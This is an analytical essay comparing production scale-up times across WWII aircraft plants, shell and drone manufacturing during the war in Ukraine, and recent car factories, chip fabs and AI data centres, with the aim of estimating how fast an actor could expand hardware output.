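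Officials disagreed about how real the shortage was. In March 1943 Charles Wilson, the chairman of the Aircraft Production Board, blamed late aircraft mainly on bad management. The AAF and the manufacturers blamed a lack of materials. Officials at the War Production Board replied that companies ordered badly and hoarded what they received. In the second quarter of 1943 the government introduced the Controlled Materials Plan, which allocated steel, copper and aluminium among users. After that summer, aluminium rarely delayed production. The plan probably helped, but manufacturers were also getting better at shaping the metal, so nobody can say how much of the shortage was caused by poor allocation.

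In Potter's account, the last bottleneck was workers. Including suppliers, the industry grew from perhaps 100,000 people in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. Few of the recruits had worked on aircraft before, so factories broke jobs into simple steps and redesigned tools. For example, a counterbalanced rivet gun let one person do work that had taken two. Women eventually made up about 40% of the workforce.

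According to the official history, the industry probably never lacked workers overall, and the evidence favours that view. Employment at the main contractors began to fall in January 1944, two months before output peaked, and official estimates of future labour needs were too high. But skilled supervisors were scarce throughout, and workers kept leaving, so in 1942 a manufacturer had to hire 2,100 people to increase its workforce by 1,000.

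Managers were also scarce, and for longer than any material. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. Executives used to walking the factory floor now had to run several plants, some a thousand miles away. In December 1942 General Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, told his staff that the new plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were working at 20% of capacity or less. The plants had their buildings by then but were short of nearly everything else.

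### Willow Run

The best-known new plant was Ford's at Willow Run, near Detroit, which the government paid for. Ford intended to build the four-engined B-24 bomber the way it built cars, on a moving line with special tooling for each part. A *Chronology* of the plant dates the start of work on the site to 18 April 1941 and the first bomber to 10 September 1942. The interval of nearly 17 months was slightly less than the average for a new assembly plant.

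Consolidated, which designed the B-24, had drawings for only about 80% of the aircraft, and many of them contradicted one another. Small manufacturers could manage with such drawings because foremen remembered the missing details and often changed a template without changing the drawing. Ford's new workers lacked this knowledge, so its engineers had to redo the whole set, turning 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 simpler ones.

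Ford's method also needed a stable design, but the government kept altering the B-24, and each change required slow, expensive work on the assembly line, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by The Henry Ford museum. Housing was also short. In August 1942 the state police evicted workers who were camping near the plant, and the first public dormitories didn't open until February 1943.

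Potter writes that the plant produced virtually nothing in its first two years, which is roughly right counting from the groundbreaking. By June 1943 its workforce had reached its peak of 42,506, but the plant was still missing its schedules. In September the AAF's procurement staff seriously suggested that the government take over the management. Ford had delivered only 1,315 complete bombers by the end of 1943. It eventually delivered 6,791, plus 1,893 sets of parts for other companies to assemble.

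Output at Willow Run then rose quickly, even though the workforce fell by a third in the year to June 1944. The official history puts the peak at 428 bombers in August 1944, but the *Chronology* puts it in March, at one bomber every 63 minutes. At that rate, a plant running round the clock would build about 700 a month, so the 63-minute figure probably counts only working hours. In 1944 Willow Run produced more airframe weight than any other American plant, and more than half as much as Germany.

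Potter thinks Willow Run's bombers came too late, because by then the army wanted the larger, longer-range B-29. That is a little harsh. General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020) notes that by 1945 only two of the five B-24 assembly lines were still running, one of them at Willow Run, so the army evidently preferred Ford's bombers to those from the lines it closed. But when the plant reached its peak, 35 to 40 months after the groundbreaking, the B-24 was no longer the bomber the army most needed. An actor that builds a highly specialised factory runs the same risk whenever designs improve faster than the factory can open.

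Ford came late to aircraft production but succeeded, unlike Andrew Higgins. After the Maritime Commission cancelled his New Orleans shipyard, Higgins got a government aircraft plant there instead. The plant cost more than $23 million and delivered two transport aircraft before the war ended.

### How much could the car factories reuse?

In December 1940 Walter Reuther, a leader of the car workers' union, proposed that the car industry build 500 fighters a day. He argued that half of its capacity was idle and that its engine plants could easily switch to aircraft engines. The companies said that only 10 or 15% of their machine tools were suitable for making munitions, while union leaders and the machine-tool industry put the share at 50%. The government soon dropped the plan, partly because it needed bombers more than fighters.

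By June 1942, about 66% of the car industry's machine tools were used for war work, and the official history concludes that the companies had underestimated what they could convert. The figure is weaker evidence for Reuther than it looks, because war work included army trucks, which car factories could make with few changes. Motor vehicles and their parts were more than half of the industry's munitions output in 1941.

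For a new product, the more useful figure is the share of the necessary tooling that the factory already has. When Ford prepared to make Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines at its Rouge complex in Dearborn, it had only about 10% of the tools it needed and had to build the rest. Aircraft engines produced 1,000 to 2,000 horsepower, compared with about 85 for a Ford V8, and weighed far less per unit of power. They also ran at full power for long periods, which car engines almost never do. Their parts therefore needed much more machining, to much finer tolerances, and 3,000 of the plant's 15,500 workers were inspectors.

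Converting a car-engine factory to make aircraft engines took about as long as building a new engine plant. The special machinery took about as long to make as a building took to put up, so already having the building saved little time. This matters today because some people argue that car plants could switch to making robots.

Much of the car industry's shift to war production involved building new plants rather than converting old ones. Ford, Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet all built new plants for aircraft engines. None of the companies would give up its car lines while its competitors kept theirs, and the government let them keep making passenger cars until the end of January 1942. Car companies still made about 56% of the 800,000 aircraft engines produced during the war. They mainly contributed managers and engineers who knew how to run a very large factory, which the aircraft companies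 lacked.

### Design changes

Mass production works best when the design is frozen, but the AAF had to keep changing its designs. The P-47 fighter went through five major revisions, including a stronger rudder, more armour and longer wings that held more fuel. Chrysler had to accommodate more than 6,000 changes to a single engine model.

As a compromise, the AAF let the factories keep making a standard model and had each aircraft altered afterwards. The first modification centre opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942, and 28 operated at one time or another. Their workers added guns, armour, radios or fuel tanks, and prepared aircraft for the desert or the Arctic. At many centres they worked outdoors with little more than a tarpaulin over the cockpit, and a part that took minutes to install on the assembly line could take hundreds of hours on a finished aircraft.

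Potter estimates that these centres took between 25 and 50% of all the labour spent on building military aircraft. This is hard to believe as an average, because the official history gives their peak workforce as a little over 45,000, while the main contractors employed up to 1.3 million. Army depots also modified aircraft, but adding the 28,000 men at the two largest in the European theatre brings the total to only about 6% of the contractors' workforce. Potter's range may be right for certain bombers. In one case, workers spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build.

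Even at 6%, the centres made a great difference to the timetable because they kept the production lines running in 1942 and 1943, when stopping for every change would have meant building far fewer aircraft. The AAF began moving more of the changes back into the factories in the summer of 1944, once it was sure of getting enough aircraft.

### How the plants became more productive

Boeing needed more than 140,000 hours of labour for a B-17 in 1941 and fewer than 20,000 in 1944. This fall was bigger than at any of the large Liberty yards, though the earliest units are again a poor baseline. Between January 1943 and January 1944, hours per aircraft still fell by 47% for the B-17 at Seattle and by 59% for the P-47 at Farmingdale, New York.

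Aircraft output grew from 1940 to 1944 mainly because the workforce grew. Output, measured by airframe weight, rose 45-fold while the workforce grew perhaps 16-fold, so output per worker only about tripled. These figures come from the official history, which nevertheless concludes that new production techniques did more than anything else to raise output. The techniques were still essential, because without them the plants couldn't have used so many untrained people.

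The Liberty ship data couldn't show how much of the rise in output per worker came from practice and how much from better equipment. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) asked instead whether pressure itself makes a plant more productive. He digitised wartime records for individual production lines and measured total factor productivity in physical units, so that higher prices would not be counted as higher efficiency.

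Comparing busy plants with quiet ones would be misleading, because the government may have sent more orders to plants that were already improving. Ilzetzki avoided this problem by using changes in strategy. When the forces needed more aircraft for one role and fewer for another, orders rose at the plants that made the first kind, regardless of how well those plants were run.

In a 2021 draft of the work, Ilzetzki found that 1% more demand raised productivity by 0.2%. If that ratio holds for large changes, doubling the demand on a plant makes it about 15% more productive. Rapping estimated a similar gain of 17% for the Liberty yards, but from a doubling of experience rather than demand.

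The gains came mostly from plants already near the limit of their capacity. These plants improved their methods, passed work to outside suppliers and tried to reduce absenteeism, which ran at 6 to 8% in the industry in 1943 and 1944. Plants with spare capacity used that instead. This suggests that managers often know of possible improvements, or could find them, but don't make them until they have no easier way to meet their orders.

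Chodorow-Reich's (2021) *Discussion* of an early draft points out that this effect is hard to separate from ordinary learning. A plant under pressure also builds more aircraft and so gains experience, and demand, output and productivity all affect one another. Using shifts in strategy solves only part of this problem, because it shows that demand raised productivity but not how. The best evidence for necessity over practice is that plants with slack gained less. Either way, the effect is modest compared with a 45-fold increase in output.

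### Information, coordination and physical limits

The first production B-29 came 37 months after design began, and the prototype flew after 27 months. Engineers spent most of the time before that flight producing information through calculations, drawings and tests. Turning finished drawings into tools was also laborious, because an aircraft's skin curves in ways that ordinary dimensions can't describe. Workers drew full cross-sections, built a steel skeleton from them, covered it in plaster and shaped the tooling to match. Computer models have since replaced most of this work. Flight testing is harder to shorten, because someone has to build the aircraft and fly it. The B-29's tests led to 900 changes before large-scale production began.

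Other delays came from poor coordination. The profit dispute caused a delay of about three months in 1940, and stopping car production sooner would have released metal and engineers. Ford would not have had to redraw the B-24 if Consolidated had kept proper records. Better planning could also have moved aluminium from hoarders to plants that were waiting for it, but it could not have supplied forgings that the presses had not yet made.

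Machine tools, aluminium plants and workers' housing were physical limits on aircraft production because they had to be built first, and the machine-tool industry was small and slow to expand. Training was partly a physical limit too, because riveters need practice however good their instructions are.

For a new assembly plant, these physical limits probably mattered most in the 18 months before the first aircraft. Confused drawings, inexperienced managers and badly timed deliveries probably caused delays mainly in the 13 months between the first aircraft and full operation. If so, perfect planning would have shortened the second period much more than the first. Even if a plant had reached full operation as soon as it delivered its first aircraft, it would still have taken 18 months to do so.

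## Shells and drones for the war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 caused a sudden surge in demand for 155 mm artillery shells, the standard heavy round of NATO armies, and first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that pilots steer by watching live video from an onboard camera. By early 2026, the United States was making about two and a half times as many shells as before the invasion, and Ukraine, whose FPV industry had begun in small workshops, was making millions of drones a year.

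Whether somebody was already making the parts in huge numbers mattered much more than how complex the product was. A shell has far fewer parts than a drone, so complexity doesn't explain the difference.

### Shell production and its targets

The European figures in the table are yearly capacities divided by 12, and capacity can be well above what factories really make.

| | United States, shells a month | European Union, shells a month |
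|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 14,000 | 19,000–33,000 |
| 2023 | 28,000 (October) | 42,000 (March) |
| 2024 | 40,000 (from about August) | 48,000 or 83,000 (mid-year) |
| 2025 | 40,000 (July) | 167,000 (forecast for December) |
| 2026 | 36,000 (March) | over 167,000 (February) |

In early 2024 the US Army planned to make 60,000 shells a month by October 2024 and 100,000 a month by October 2025 (Defense One, 2024). Production reached 40,000 a month and stayed there for most of a year (Minadeo, 2025, *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*), and the Army then moved the target to spring 2026. The Pentagon's inspector general put the March 2026 rate at 36,000, according to *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The drop may not be real, because the Army and the inspector general may have counted differently.

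American shell output doubled in about 20 months, by October 2023, but rose by less than half after that. The United States has given away, sold or fired more than 3.6 million shells since the invasion, according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). Replacing them at 36,000 a month would take more than eight years.

European growth is harder to measure, partly because the starting point is uncertain. Finabel (2024), a centre for cooperation among European armies, gives 230,000 shells a year at the time of the invasion, while Абрамович, in *НАТО наростить виробництво артилерійських снарядів до 4 мільйонів на рік*, gives 300,000 to 400,000. In June 2024 Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the defence industry, said that capacity had doubled from 500,000 a year in March 2023 and would reach 1.7 million by December (Nordot, *EU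 Commissioner*). But a group of journalists found that real capacity might be less than half of what officials stated (RFE/RL, *EU Shell-Production Capacity, Supplies To Ukraine Fall Far Short Of Promises*). People in the industry put real capacity at about 580,000, according to UBN's *The EU severely overestimated its ability to produce 155-mm projectiles for Ukraine* (2024). In May 2023 the EU had promised Ukraine a million shells within 12 months, but it delivered only about half on time.

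The later figures are better, but they don't fit together well. In February 2026 Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, told Interfax-Ukraine that Europe was making more than two million shells a year (*Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine*, 2026). In July NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, forecast that the whole alliance would be able to make about four million a year by 2027, almost twice as many as in 2025 (NATO, 2026). That implies the alliance made only a little over two million in 2025, including American shells, so the EU probably made fewer than two million that year.

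If EU capacity reached two million by the end of 2025, it had doubled every 15 to 20 months since the invasion. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, gives a consistent estimate, that combined American and European output went from no growth to multiplying by 1.7 each year. If the industry's lower figure for mid-2024 is also right, most of Europe's increase came in the following 18 months, when capacity doubled about every ten months. Such a delay would be expected if new plants took two or three years to start contributing.

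### Why shell production rose slowly

One factory forges and machines a shell's steel body, and another fills it with explosive. The inspector general named the steel bodies as the limit on reaching 100,000 shells a month, according to Army Times (2026). Three of the Army's four suppliers were behind schedule in March 2026:

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
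| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Ingersoll, Ontario | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |

The working plants made 46,000 shell bodies a month, but the Army finished only 36,000 shells a month. Unless the two figures were counted differently, something besides the supply of bodies was also limiting production. The Army had also missed its goal for filling shells, although it expects to be able to fill 140,000 a month by December 2027.

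The Army spent $4.5 billion on producing these shells between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026), so money wasn't the main problem. The Army expected the three working suppliers to reach 71,000 shell bodies a month by September 2026, still well short of its goal.

The worst failure came from an attempt to save time. General Dynamics received the order for the Mesquite plant in November 2022. It proposed adapting available machinery designed for an older type of shell, because new equipment would take longer to get, and the Army accepted the risk. The plant held its opening ceremony 18 months after the order, but after 40 months and $469 million it had not made one acceptable shell body. General Dynamics now plans to spend $200 million of its own money and replace equipment that didn't meet standards, according to Altman. An actor racing to use a short AI lead would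 be tempted to take the same sort of shortcut.

Even a project that went much better took more than a year to start production. Fiorenza reports in *Rheinmetall opens 155 mm artillery shell plant in Unterlüß* that Rheinmetall, a German arms company, began test production at its new plant there about 15 months after breaking ground. The company planned to make 25,000 shells in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and up to 350,000 a year from 2027. Calship took nearly 14 months to deliver its first ship, so the start-up delay for a heavy industrial plant was about as long as in 1941.

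Explosives and propellant (the charge that drives the shell out of the gun) were another bottleneck, especially in Europe. The plants that make them handle dangerous chemicals, so they need specialised equipment, safety permits and a lot of empty land around them. VSquare described a Polish factory as "the last surviving TNT plant in Europe or North America". In the United States, the Army's head of acquisition said that machine tools and explosives-making machinery took the longest to acquire and install, according to Task & Purpose's *Army ramping up production of 155mm artillery shells next year*.

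The EU set aside €500 million to expand production of shells and their ingredients. It gave €66.7 million of this to Chemring Nobel, a Norwegian company that wants to more than double its output of explosives. By October 2025 the company had finished major stages of construction and installed key equipment, according to the European Commission's *ASAP* (2025). Buying an existing plant is quicker, but it adds nothing to Europe's total production capacity until the new owner expands the plant. Grosswald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* describes how Czechoslovak Group, an arms manufacturer, acquired two existing plants in 15 months to secure its supply of propellant ingredients.

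Governments were also slow to place orders. Finabel lists the lack of long-term contracts among the main causes of Europe's shortage. Without them, a company that builds a plant for a two-year spike in demand may be left with an idle factory. American aircraft manufacturers had the same worry in 1940. In December 2024, Kubilius said that European governments were still not ordering enough, according to The Kyiv Independent. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

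Europe's slow start is weak evidence about how fast factories *can* expand, because the surge in demand reached manufacturers late. The start-up delays at Mesquite and Unterlüß are better evidence, since the companies there had the go-ahead and began building.

### Drone production

Drone figures are less reliable than shell figures. Most come from officials of countries at war, who may exaggerate, and some cover only FPV drones while others cover every type.

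| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 140,000 of all types |
| 2024 | over 2 million | over 1.5 million of all types |
| 2025 | 4.5 million FPV drones (planned purchases) | 2 million FPV drones (Ukrainian estimate of Russia's plan) |
| 2026 | 6–9 million FPV drones, or 10 million of all types | – |

President Putin gave the Russian figures for 2023 and 2024. *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine is expected to make 6 to 7 million FPV drones in 2026. An unofficial estimate from November, in РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, is 8 to 9 million. President Zelensky's figure of 10 million a year covers all types of drone, and he wants to reach 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). A month earlier, a senior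 defence ministry official had spoken of four million drones a year, according to *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help* (Korshak, 2026). Zelensky may have been describing the current rate or what the factories could make with enough money.

*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025. That is a rise of about 270%, not the 370% in the title, and it covers deliveries under the ministry's contracts rather than all production. It still implies a doubling time of little more than six months.

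Growth looks slower in the yearly totals. If Ukraine made two million drones in 2024 and makes six to nine million in 2026, output doubled every 11 to 15 months. On the official figures, this is only somewhat faster than the growth of European shell capacity. Drones had a much larger advantage earlier, when Ukraine went from workshops to two million drones a year while most of the new shell plants were still being planned or built. Russia's drone output rose about elevenfold in 2024 alone, by Putin's figures. Drone makers took much less time to start up, and they grew very fast while their volumes were small.

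Ukraine's output might have grown even faster with more money. The official Korshak quotes said it could reach 20 million a year if allies helped. The growth so far is therefore a minimum estimate of how fast this kind of production can grow.

### Parts from the consumer market

Drone workshops could buy motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards that were already being made, mostly in China, for hobby drones and other consumer goods. Their workers needed benches, hand tools and some training. To expand, a workshop ordered more parts and hired more people, and hundreds of small firms could do this at once. They also risked little if orders stopped, so they could start without the long contracts that shell manufacturers wanted.

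The supply of common parts far exceeded what the war required. Denain and Rivière put world production of cameras at 7 billion a year. Ten million drones with one camera each would use about 0.14% of a year's output. They conclude that drone output can rise before anyone builds large dedicated factories.

The weakness of this method is its dependence on China. Ukraine and Russia both buy Chinese parts, and Ukrainian firms that make their own motors and circuit boards often still need Chinese magnets, battery cells or chips. China began restricting exports of some drones and drone parts in 2023. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker that had moved most of its supply chain out of China but still bought its batteries there. Skydio had to ration customers to one battery per drone and did not expect new suppliers until the following spring. It therefore expected to need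 about half a year to replace a single ordinary part, which is as long as many estimates of an AI lead.

Zakharchenko reports that the United States is also far behind Ukraine in making small drones. One likely reason is that a law passed in December 2019 bars the American military from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios or cameras, so its suppliers have had to find or build other sources. Another is weak demand, because the United States hasn't needed millions of FPV drones for a war of its own. The two effects are hard to separate, but the American experience suggests that drone production can scale quickly mainly for those who can buy Chinese parts.

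### World output and one country's output

Denain and Rivière estimate that the war raised the annual multiplier of world FPV drone production from 1.11 to 1.32. By that measure, drone production responded less than shell production, whose multiplier rose from 1.0 to 1.7. The result is a misleading guide to how quickly a single country can expand production.

It comes from the large starting volume. Suppose the world makes 10 million drones in one year, and output would have risen by 11% anyway, to 11.1 million. If a country with almost no drone industry adds another two million, world output rises by 31%, even though that country's own output has grown many times over. Denain and Rivière label their series FPV drones, but it probably includes many consumer models, because its growth is close to that of all drones. They think the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025.

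If Ukraine's output rises by five million in 2026, that increase alone would add almost a third to the 2025 world total.

A country's own output is the right measure for an actor that wants more drones than its rival and can buy parts from abroad. World output is more relevant when the actor wants so many drones that parts factories everywhere would have to expand. Ukraine's growth can't be extrapolated to the whole world, because countries can't all take a larger share of the same parts at once.

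### Existing parts or a new supply chain

Estimates of production time should therefore separate hardware that an actor can assemble from existing parts from hardware that needs a new supply chain. This means comparing how much of each input the actor needs with how much the world already makes, and checking whether the actor can buy it. If every input is plentiful and for sale, the start-up delay is mainly the time to order parts and train workers. But if even one essential input needs a new plant, the whole product has to wait for that plant, which the shell plants suggest would take at least 15 months.

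How fast an actor could scale up production depends on the product, the volume and the manufacturer's access to parts. Making a million drones a year may take only a tiny share of the world's motors, while making a billion would require new motor factories. A company in Shenzhen can buy the parts and assemble them, but an American company in a conflict with China might first have to build a supply of motors and batteries, and could lose a lead of three to nine months before its output rose much.

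## How long factories, chip plants and data centres take to build now

A new plant goes through five stages. Its owner finds a site and obtains permits, puts up the building, installs the equipment and tests it until the products meet their specifications (known as qualifying it), makes the first usable product, and then works up to full volume. Advertised building times are usually shorter than the full start-up delay because they rarely cover all five stages. Companies and governments often count from the groundbreaking, which leaves out the permits, and some stop counting at trial production, before there is anything to sell.

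Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory takes six to nine months in China at best, and more often ten to twelve, while most Western countries need two years or more. They estimate that refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Recent projects fit the Chinese range fairly well, but the range for an American refit looks too short.

| Plant | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
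| Tesla cars, Shanghai | groundbreaking, January 2019 | trial production | 8–9 months |
| Tesla cars, Shanghai | groundbreaking, January 2019 | first cars handed over, December 2019 | 12 months |
| Tesla grid batteries, Shanghai | groundbreaking, May 2024 | opening, February 2025 | 9 months |
| Ford battery cells, Michigan | announcement, 2023 | first cells shipped, November 2026 | 3–4 years |
| Ford conversion, Louisville | end of old models, December 2025 | first prototypes, early 2027 (planned) | 13–15 months |
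| Recent chip plants, Taiwan | permits and design | first wafers | 19–20 months |
| TSMC's first chip plant, Arizona | start of construction, March 2021 | high volume, early 2025 | nearly 4 years |
| Colossus 1 data centre, Memphis | first site work, April 2024 | 100,000 chips running | 4 months |
| Colossus 2 data centre, Memphis | land clearing, February 2025 | first 239 megawatts running | under 8 months |

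### Car and battery factories

The standard example of a fast factory is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai. Tesla signed an agreement with the city in July 2018 and got approval to use the land in October, according to Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019). It broke ground on 7 January 2019. Denain and Rivière count eight months from then to trial production, and The Verge Today (2019) reported that Tesla was making trial cars by October. On 30 December the company delivered the first 15 cars, all to its own employees, and customers had to wait until January, according to Fortune's *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai* (2019). The first deliveries therefore came about 17 months after the agreement and almost exactly a year after groundbreaking, whereas Willow Run took nearly 17 months from groundbreaking.

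In February 2025 Tesla opened a second Shanghai plant to make Megapacks, container-sized batteries that store electricity for the grid. It took nine months from groundbreaking, three months less than the car plant, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025). The comparison is a little unfair because the battery plant cost 1.45 billion yuan, while the first phase of the car plant alone cost 16 billion, according to China Daily's *Tesla's $7b Shanghai plant begins trial production*. Neither plant came close to six months. Denain and Rivière's Chinese range assumes massive demand and unlimited money, so its lower end is a guess about how fast building could go in an emergency, not a speed that a car or battery maker has achieved.

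Ford's battery plant in Marshall, Michigan, is a useful Western comparison because Ford took several steps that should save time. It licensed a proven cell design from CATL, the largest battery manufacturer. By June 2025 the structure was complete, and the production equipment was already making sample cells at the supplier's site while workers trained on it (Ford, 2025). The plant still took another 17 months to ship its first cells, for use in prototype trucks, on 18 November 2026, which Ford (2026) calls "on schedule". In mid-2026 it was still making cells for final testing (Electric Cars Report).

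Making battery cells is harder than assembling them into Megapacks, and parts of Ford's Michigan plant had to be converted into clean rooms before production could start. But Ford was also in no hurry. It announced the plant in 2023 with production planned for 2026, and the truck that needs the cells goes on sale in 2027. The plant is therefore weak evidence of how fast a Western company could build in an emergency. Rheinmetall's shell plant in Germany is better evidence. It began test production about 15 months after groundbreaking, which suggests that "two years or more" is too pessimistic for a project with urgent government backing.

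### The Louisville conversion

Denain and Rivière cite Ford's assembly plant in Louisville, Kentucky, as their example of a fast refit. They say it switched from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, but that figure dates from April 2026, when the conversion was far from finished.

The last petrol models left the line at Ford's Louisville plant in December 2025, according to InsideEVs. By February 2026 crews had stripped the 3-million-square-foot building to an empty shell, removing almost 25,000 tons of scrap. In August 2026 Ford told a reporter that the conversion was done, then corrected itself and said that work was still under way (Kothari, 2026, *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck*). Ford (2026) expects the first prototypes in the first quarter of 2027 and trucks for customers later that year. If nothing slips, the first prototype will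 come 13 to 15 months after the last petrol model, and 17 to 19 months after Ford's public announcement in August 2025.

Some of this time is needed because Ford is replacing the single moving line with three lines that build the front, the rear and the battery floor of the truck separately before joining them, a method no Ford plant has used before. A refit for a more familiar product could be quicker. Six months is plausible for a new model of car on much the same line but would be optimistic for a product as different as a robot, because a manufacturer would have to remove the old equipment and design, order and test its replacement.

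### Chip plants

Chip plants, or fabs, take longer to build. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, studied 635 fabs from 1990 to 2020 and found an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from groundbreaking to production. TrendForce gives national averages of 584 days in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States, which makes the American average only 13% longer than the Taiwanese one.

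Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, estimates that a fab takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, a much wider gap than the think tank found. Exyte starts counting earlier, at permits and design, and stops at the first wafers, the silicon discs on which a fab makes chips. Slow American permits would explain some of the difference between the two sets of figures, but not why Exyte's time for Taiwan is shorter than the think tank's average despite covering more stages. Exyte is probably basing its numbers on recent, well-run projects, such as a very large fab in Taiwan that took about 20 months, so they are best treated as a contractor's estimate of good practice.

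The cause is also somewhat uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the difference to permits and to American crews not building around the clock. TechSpot, reporting the same comparison, gives Taiwan's greater experience as the main reason.

The first Arizona fab of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads in advanced chips, supports the second explanation, because faster permits would not have solved the labour problems there. The building was constructed between March 2021 and July 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Completes Construction of 5nm Fab 21 in Arizona*. *Epilogue* (2026) reports that test production began only in late 2024 and high-volume production in early 2025, about a year late. Fitting out the building and getting the equipment to work took far longer than constructing it. TSMC couldn't find enough skilled people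 to install the machines, and it didn't reach an agreement with the construction unions until late 2023, according to Fortune (2024).

(The often-repeated figure of five years for this fab, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*, fits the dates only if the count begins with TSMC's announcement in 2020. From the start of construction it was nearly four.)

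TSMC expects to bring its second Arizona fab into production faster than its first. Equipment was due to start moving in during the last quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), and the company is aiming for volume production in the second half of 2027, roughly a year after the first machine arrives. The first fab took about two and a half years from finished shell to volume production, although this interval also includes fitting out the building. If the second fab keeps to its schedule, a good part of the first one's delay came from learning to build in a new country. TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026 but has given no production date, according to *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026).

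Even TSMC expects a chip plant to take much longer than a car factory. SemiWiki quotes its chairman, C.C. Wei, as saying in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and that another one to two years follow. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he put the whole process at five to seven years for a new generation of chips, including developing the technology. An actor content with today's chips could skip the development but not the rest. It could also convert existing lines, as TSMC is doing in Taiwan by moving equipment from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production. This yields more of the newer chips but fewer of the older ones.

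### Data centres

AI data centres now go up faster than any of these factories. The best-known case is Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built inside a disused Electrolux appliance factory. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk said it took 122 days from start to finish. Satellite images broadly support this. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first work on the site to 24 April 2024 and the full 100,000 chips to 2 September, 131 days later. Nvidia, which supplied the chips, said training began 19 days after the first rack of computers arrived, according to Lightwave's *NVIDIA’s 800G Ethernet switch powers the AI-based Colossal supercomputer*. Adding the second 100,000 chips took another five and a half months.

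Colossus 2, nearby, is the fastest very large project of 2025 and 2026, though not quite as fast as reported. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that it reached 200 megawatts in six months, compared with about 15 months for similar clusters by other companies, and that a gigawatt was possible three months later. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site had enough cooling for 200 megawatts after six months, but the first chips, which drew about 239 megawatts, came online in October 2025, nearly eight months after land clearing began. By mid-June 2026 the site drew 946 megawatts. In the working formula, that is a start-up delay of just under eight months followed by a doubling time of four months. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate to 1,246 megawatts.

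These figures cover only the computers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* would normally add about 40% for cooling and other equipment at a site like this. With that addition, Colossus 2 probably passed one gigawatt between April and June 2026, 13 to 15 months after work began. xAI had projected 12 months. Other companies' sites take up to 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which includes projections for unfinished sites.

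A data centre, like a drone workshop, is quick to build because someone else has already made the difficult parts. The builder has to house the chips, cool them and supply them with power. The chips in Colossus came from fabs that had taken years to build, so its construction time indicates how fast an actor could put chips to use, but very little about how fast it could get more of them made.

### After the first product

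A newly opened plant may not run at full volume. Tesla designed the first phase of its Shanghai plant for 250,000 cars a year, but its goal for early 2020, several months after the first trial cars, was 3,000 a week, about 60% of that rate. Ford's Michigan plant had hired just over 500 of its planned 1,700 workers by June 2026 and expected to have 800 at the end of the year, according to Ford's *BlueOval Battery Park Michigan Hits Hiring and LFP Production Milestones* (2026). It therefore shipped its first cells with less than half its eventual workforce.

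For fabs, this stage can last as long as some factories take to build, if Wei's figure of one to two years is right. TSMC's first Arizona fab avoided the high defect rates that some fear from inexperienced staff at new sites. Its early yield, the share of chips that work, was about the same as in Taiwan, probably because TSMC was repeating a process it had already mastered there. The wartime aircraft plants, which had no such process to copy, took 13 months on average to get from the first aircraft to full operation.

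### What made the fast projects fast

All the fast projects made or installed products that already existed. Tesla was already making the Model 3 and large storage batteries in the United States when it built its Shanghai plants, and xAI filled Colossus with standard Nvidia hardware. Ford is introducing both a new truck and a new way of assembling it in Louisville, which helps explain why refitting that plant is taking longer than Tesla took to build a factory on empty land.

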